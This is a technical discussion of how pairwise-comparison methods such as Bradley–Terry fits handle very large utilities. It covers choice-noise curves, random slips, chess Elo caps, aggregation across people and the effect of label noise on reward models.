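The most obvious objection is that all of these questions except timing require more effort from each person. But a small sample of detailed answers can be more useful than a huge sample of poor ones. In the caption example, 4.76% of viewers value captions at 100, and no number of single comparisons between captions and a clear picture would reveal this. A random sample of 400 viewers would include about 19 of them. If each viewer gave a roughly accurate answer about strength, the average value of captions would be 4.76 with a standard error of about 1.1, far above the clear picture's 0.03. A sample that small would fail only if the people with the greatest needs were much rarer, for example one in 10,000.

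A second objection is that people are bad at reporting how strong their preferences are. Chittepu and colleagues cite evidence that annotators who agree on which answer is better can still give inconsistent scores. Such random errors average out over many people, but the bias from saturation doesn't. Systematic errors are more serious. A scale with a maximum score hides very large utilities, and someone who knows that strong preferences count for more has a reason to exaggerate. Gambles and response times are harder to exaggerate by accident, but people could learn to manipulate them too.

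Aiyer and Shao's method needs the same person to compare the same pair on the same task twice. Platforms such as Arena collect fewer than three votes per user on average, and these usually concern different prompts and models. A platform could ask a few randomly chosen users to repeat a comparison, but people who remember their first answer may give it again, which would make their preferences look stronger than they are. Recording response times avoids this problem and requires no extra votes, but Echenique and colleagues note that the standard datasets for training language models don't yet include them.

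## Where the views disagree

All four responses agree that an ordinary set of comparisons contains little information about a very large utility. They disagree about how much this matters, which depends on how people choose between very unequal options, what a large utility measures, and which decision it will be used to make.

### How do people choose when the gap is large?

Converting a win rate of 99.995% into a scaled gap of 10 requires the logistic curve to be accurate at win rates very close to 100%. Other curves give similar results for options close in utility but very different results for options far apart. The table compares logistic noise with normal noise and with Cauchy noise, which produces extreme errors far more often. All three curves have the same slope at a gap of zero.

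| Gap | Chance of losing, logistic | Normal | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 11% | 18% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.61% | 9.8% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 0.0085% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.00000002% | 4.0% |

Suppose option A beats ordinary options 99.75% of the time and option B beats them 99.995% of the time. The logistic curve gives A a utility of 6 and B a utility of 10. The normal curve gives them 4.5 and 6.2, and the Cauchy curve gives them 164 and about 8,900.

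A good fit does not rule out such errors. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the logistic curve is wrong, a Bradley–Terry fit approaches the model whose choice probabilities are closest to the true ones. But two models can have nearly the same choice probabilities and very different utility gaps.

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, tested the logistic and normal curves on votes from Chatbot Arena. They fitted utilities to half the votes, measured how far the predictions were from the other half, and compared that distance with a threshold from simulations in which the model was true. Across many random splits, the distance exceeded the threshold about 10% of the time for small groups of language models and about 60% of the time for 21 models. The curve may not be the cause, because disagreement between voters or a bias towards the first answer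 shown would also worsen the fit. No simulated win probability exceeded 98%, so the test provides little evidence about larger utility gaps.

Chess has more lopsided contests. In the Elo formula, a lead of 400 rating points means odds of 10 to 1, or a scaled gap of 2.3, with a draw counting as half a win. *Repairing the FIDE Standard Elo rating system* (Smerdon, 2023) quotes the statistician Jeff Sonas's finding that players with this lead scored less than 80%, when the rules of the international chess federation, FIDE, predicted 92%. According to FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), the federation compressed its rating system in March 2024 so that results would again match its predictions. Compressing the ratings assumes that they were wrong, rather than the curve, but the results alone aren't enough to tell which was.

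Analysts can also learn from the data the curve that relates the gap in strength between two players to the probability that the stronger one wins. In *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, Yamasaki (2026) alternates between estimating the players' strengths and estimating this curve, which may take any shape that never falls as the gap grows. In tests on sports results, this improved the rankings in most cases. It also predicted win rates better for tennis generally, and for football and baseball when data was scarce. However, the learned curve is flat beyond the largest gap in the data, so it can't help measure the utility of an option far above the rest.

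Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, explains when we can recover the sizes of gaps without knowing the curve. If we stretch the large gaps and change the curve to match, the predicted choices stay the same. But gaps must also add up, so if x leads y by 1 and y leads z by 1, x must lead z by 2. Only multiplying every gap by the same number always preserves such sums. This argument needs comparisons among at least three options, including pairs separated by small steps, so it again depends on intermediate options.

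### Slips put a ceiling on the win rate

People also make mistakes that have nothing to do with utility, such as pressing the wrong button. In the earlier example, a judge answered 2% of questions at random, and half of those answers went to the worse option. B's estimated gap therefore levelled off at 4.6 instead of 10, much as it would under a deliberate cap.

| Share of answers that are random | Highest possible win rate | Largest scaled gap a logistic fit reports |
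|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% | 5.3 |
| 2% | 99% | 4.6 |
| 5% | 97.5% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 95% | 2.9 |
| 20% | 90% | 2.2 |

If 2% of answers are random, the fitted utilities of A and B are 4.38 and 4.59 instead of 6 and 10. Distinguishing their win rates against ordinary options then takes about 35,000 comparisons of each, nine times as many as without random answers.

Correcting for slips requires a very accurate estimate of how common they are. If 2.5% of answers are random but the analyst assumes 2%, B's estimated gap is 6.0 instead of 10, which makes B look like A.

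The best measurements of slip rates come from perception experiments, where one answer is correct. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, assumed a slip rate of 2% for people detecting faint patterns. In *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, accuracy at recognising objects levelled off near 95% on easy tasks, which implies a slip rate of about 10%. The rate for preferences may be higher or lower.

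People often change their minds when they judge AI answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. If they had first called an answer "much better", they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) for "slightly better". If all the "much better" pairs had the same utility gap and nobody answered at random, a repeat rate of 74% would imply a scaled gap of only 1.7. But enormous gaps would also produce that rate if people answered 31% of questions at random.

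Slips may be more common for some pairs than for others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets the chance that an answer is reversed depend on features such as the length and readability of the two texts. This is more realistic than a constant rate, but it makes large gaps even harder to identify. A 95% win rate could come from a scaled gap of 2.9 with no reversals or a gap of 10 with 5% of answers reversed.

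Errors can also be systematic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Two experiments would do much to settle how people choose when the utility gap is large. The first tests the curve that relates utility gaps to win rates, using gaps small enough that the better option still loses fairly often. If x beats y 88% of the time and y beats z 88% of the time, the logistic curve predicts that x beats z 98.2% of the time, the normal curve 99.1% and the Cauchy curve 94%. Once we know the first two win rates accurately, about 2,000 comparisons of x with z would distinguish these predictions.

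The other experiment measures slips with comparisons that should be very easy, which *Psychophysical measurements in children* calls catch trials. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* points out that errors on easy comparisons can have other causes, and that only a ceiling on performance counts as evidence of slips. Researchers should therefore use several very large gaps and check that the loss rate stops falling.

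Researchers should also ask each person the same question more than once, to tell mistakes from sincere disagreement. If 1% of people sincerely prefer one option and everyone else prefers the other, the more popular option can't win more than 99% of the time, even if nobody makes a mistake. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability together with the true preferences, but it assumes that the annotators share those preferences, so someone with unusual tastes would look unreliable.

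Until someone runs such tests, a scaled gap much above 4 estimated only from direct comparisons depends mostly on the assumed curve and slip rate. This is a reason to use win rates or a cap with existing data. It is a weaker reason to do so with new data that include intermediate options, because no single step then needs to be large.

### What does a very large utility mean?

Bradley–Terry utility measures differences in units of choice noise. A scaled gap of 10 means that someone almost always picks the better option, which is not quite the same as caring a great deal about the difference.

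Someone offered £11 or £10 will almost always take the £11. If they misread the amounts and choose wrongly once in a thousand times, the scaled gap is 6.9. The same person may pick the better of two complicated insurance policies only 60% of the time, a scaled gap of 0.4, even if the better policy is worth £500 more to them. The scaled gap is 17 times larger for the £1 difference than for the £500 one because the first comparison is so much easier, so a single β can't describe both choices.

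Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures differences between outcomes through choices between gambles. If someone's preferences between gambles satisfy certain consistency axioms, we can assign utilities to outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Suppose an ordinary option is worth 0 and B is worth 10. If the person is indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of the ordinary option, A is worth 6.

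The two kinds of utility can disagree even when every comparison is equally easy. Suppose a person's choices between sure options give A a utility of 6 and B a utility of 10, but the person is cautious about risk and maximises the expected square root of these numbers. They need a 77% chance of B before they give up A, since √6/√10 ≈ 0.77. Both scales rank the options in the same order but space them differently.

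Researchers could test this by measuring the utilities of A and B through chains of intermediate options, predicting the chance of B at which people are indifferent, and then offering them the gambles. If the prediction fails, the Bradley–Terry utilities are wrong for decisions under risk, however accurately we measure them.

We can't add utilities across people on either scale without a further assumption. Suppose Ana prefers x to y by a scaled gap of 6, and Ben prefers y to x by 4. If they have the same β, x has the higher total. If Ben's β is half of Ana's, his gap is 8 in her units and y has the higher total. We can't settle this from their choices between gambles, because multiplying all of Ben's utilities by 100 changes none of those choices.

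Each common convention for comparing people's utilities favors one side of the disagreement. Giving everyone the same β means that people who choose more consistently count for more. Scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 gives each person the same total stake, so no one's needs can be 100 times greater than another's. Evidence beyond pairwise choices can make one convention more plausible than another. For example, such evidence gives us good reason to think that a broken leg is worse for one person than a mosquito bite is for another.

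The argument for counting extreme intensity is that some needs really are extreme. Suppose relief from agony is worth 1,000 to one person, and two others would each gain 3 from a small convenience. With a cap of 4.6, the relief counts for 4.6 and the conveniences for 6, so the capped total favors the conveniences. A cap can also go against a preference everyone shares, as in the earlier choice between two language models.

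One argument for a limit is that without one, a one-in-a-million chance of an outcome worth 100 million has an expected utility of 100, more than A for certain. The decision then depends almost entirely on the outcome's probability and utility, both of which are very hard to check. Similarly, one person's gain of 7 million would outweigh a loss of 6 for each of a million others. Some people reject that result as unfair even if the numbers are correct, because they think there is a limit to how much anyone can ask of everyone else.

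These are serious reasons to limit large utilities, but they don't support a limit as low as 4.6. That figure comes from how often people choose correctly and has nothing to do with fairness or with which risks are reasonable. A limit can also be gradual. Replacing u with log(1 + u) would greatly reduce the influence of huge utilities while keeping 10 above 6.

We can use more choice data to test whether the two scales agree for one person, but that wouldn't settle how to compare Ana with Ben or how much weight an extreme need deserves. Whoever makes the decision has to state an assumption about both and check whether other reasonable assumptions would change the result.

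### When does the decision depend on the size?

If we can have either A or B for certain, we only need to know that B is better. If the choice is between A for certain and a gamble on B, we also need to know how much better B is. If A has utility 6, B has utility 10 and getting neither has utility 0, a 70% chance of B is worth 7, which is better than A for certain. If we cap utility at 4.6, A and B are both worth 4.6 and the gamble is worth 3.2, so A is better. Under the cap, A is still better when the chance of B is 99%.

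This decision also depends on the assumptions about curves and slips. The table gives the lowest chance of B that makes the gamble as good as A.

| Source of the utilities | A | B | Chance of B needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve, no slips | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| Normal curve, same win rates | 4.5 | 6.2 | 72% |
| Cauchy curve, same win rates | 164 | 8,900 | 1.8% |
| Logistic curve, ignoring 2% random answers | 4.38 | 4.59 | 95% |
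| Cap of 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 100% |

If the actual chance of B is 1%, A is the better choice in every row, and we can stop gathering information about the utilities. If it is 70%, the better choice depends on the row, and better information about the utilities would be worth gathering.

Saturation matters little for leaderboards, because a leaderboard mainly needs to put models in the right order, and the hard cases are usually models that are close together. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), crowdworkers and experts often disagreed about individual answers, but their judgments ranked six language models identically. The same amount of disagreement would change a ranking of ten models with probability 0.86.

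Size matters more to someone using the leaderboard, such as a buyer deciding whether the best model is good enough to justify twice the price. Choosing a model is also a gamble, because a model's answers vary in quality. To rank the steady and erratic models from the earlier example by average utility, the buyer would need to know how good the erratic model's best answers are.

Chess is an example of how a cap can affect a leaderboard. FIDE's 400-point rule treats any rating gap above 400 points as 400, so the favourite's expected score never exceeds 92% and a grandmaster gains at least 0.8 points for beating even a very weak player. Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, reports that in October 2025 FIDE removed the cap for players rated above 2650, to stop them from collecting points against weak opponents.

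The new rule has the opposite fault. It predicts a score of 100% for a lead of 750 points, but in 199 games between players rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents rated below 2000, the favourites scored 96.5%. Sonas calculates that a top player who scores a typical 12.5 out of 13 against such opponents would gain 5 points under the old rule and lose 5 under the new one. He suggests that a cap of 500 or 600 points would probably have been more accurate. A cap on predictions works best when it is close to the highest average score that favourites reach in practice, which we can measure.

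**Training one model for many people.** A developer who serves many people can't avoid questions of size, because improving answers for some users may make them worse for others. Suppose one model gives everyone an answer worth 6, while another gives some users an answer worth 10 and the rest an answer worth 0. The responses disagree about how many users must benefit before the second model is better:

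- By win rate, it is better if more than 51% of users benefit.
- By average utility, the threshold is 60%.
- By average utility capped at 4.6, everyone would have to benefit.

If 55% benefit, the second model wins 54% of comparisons but has a lower average utility, 5.5 against 6. If 70% benefit, it has both the higher win rate and the higher average utility, and only the capped average favours the first model. Someone might still choose the first because it leaves nobody with a worthless answer. That reason concerns how benefits are distributed, and it would apply even if we knew every utility exactly. The maximal lottery's capped guarantee doesn't resolve the disagreement, since it only limits how much capped utility can be lost by choosing on win rate.

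Training methods use the sizes of learned rewards as well as their order, and errors in the data can shrink the sizes without changing the order much. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models after reversing a random share of people's choices. Reversing 16% of them halved the average reward gap in a small model, and reversing 33% halved it in a larger one. Yet reversing 10% lowered the accuracy of pairwise predictions by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss a large change in the rewards. The reward-shaping experiments found that bounding the rewards limits the damage from scores that are too high, but bounding doesn't restore gaps that are too small.

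The size of the top utilities matters most in choices under risk. Suppose a clinic can offer a treatment that reliably gives moderate relief or one that cures some patients and does nothing for the rest. To choose between them, the clinic needs to know the chance of a cure and how much more a cure is worth than moderate relief. Knowing that patients prefer a cure to moderate relief 98% of the time isn't enough to decide.

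For one patient, the clinic may not need to estimate utilities. It can explain the odds and ask which treatment the patient wants. The answer doesn't depend on the shape of a utility curve, although the patient still has to understand the probabilities. For a policy that covers many patients, the clinic also has to decide how to weigh one patient's relief against another's cure.
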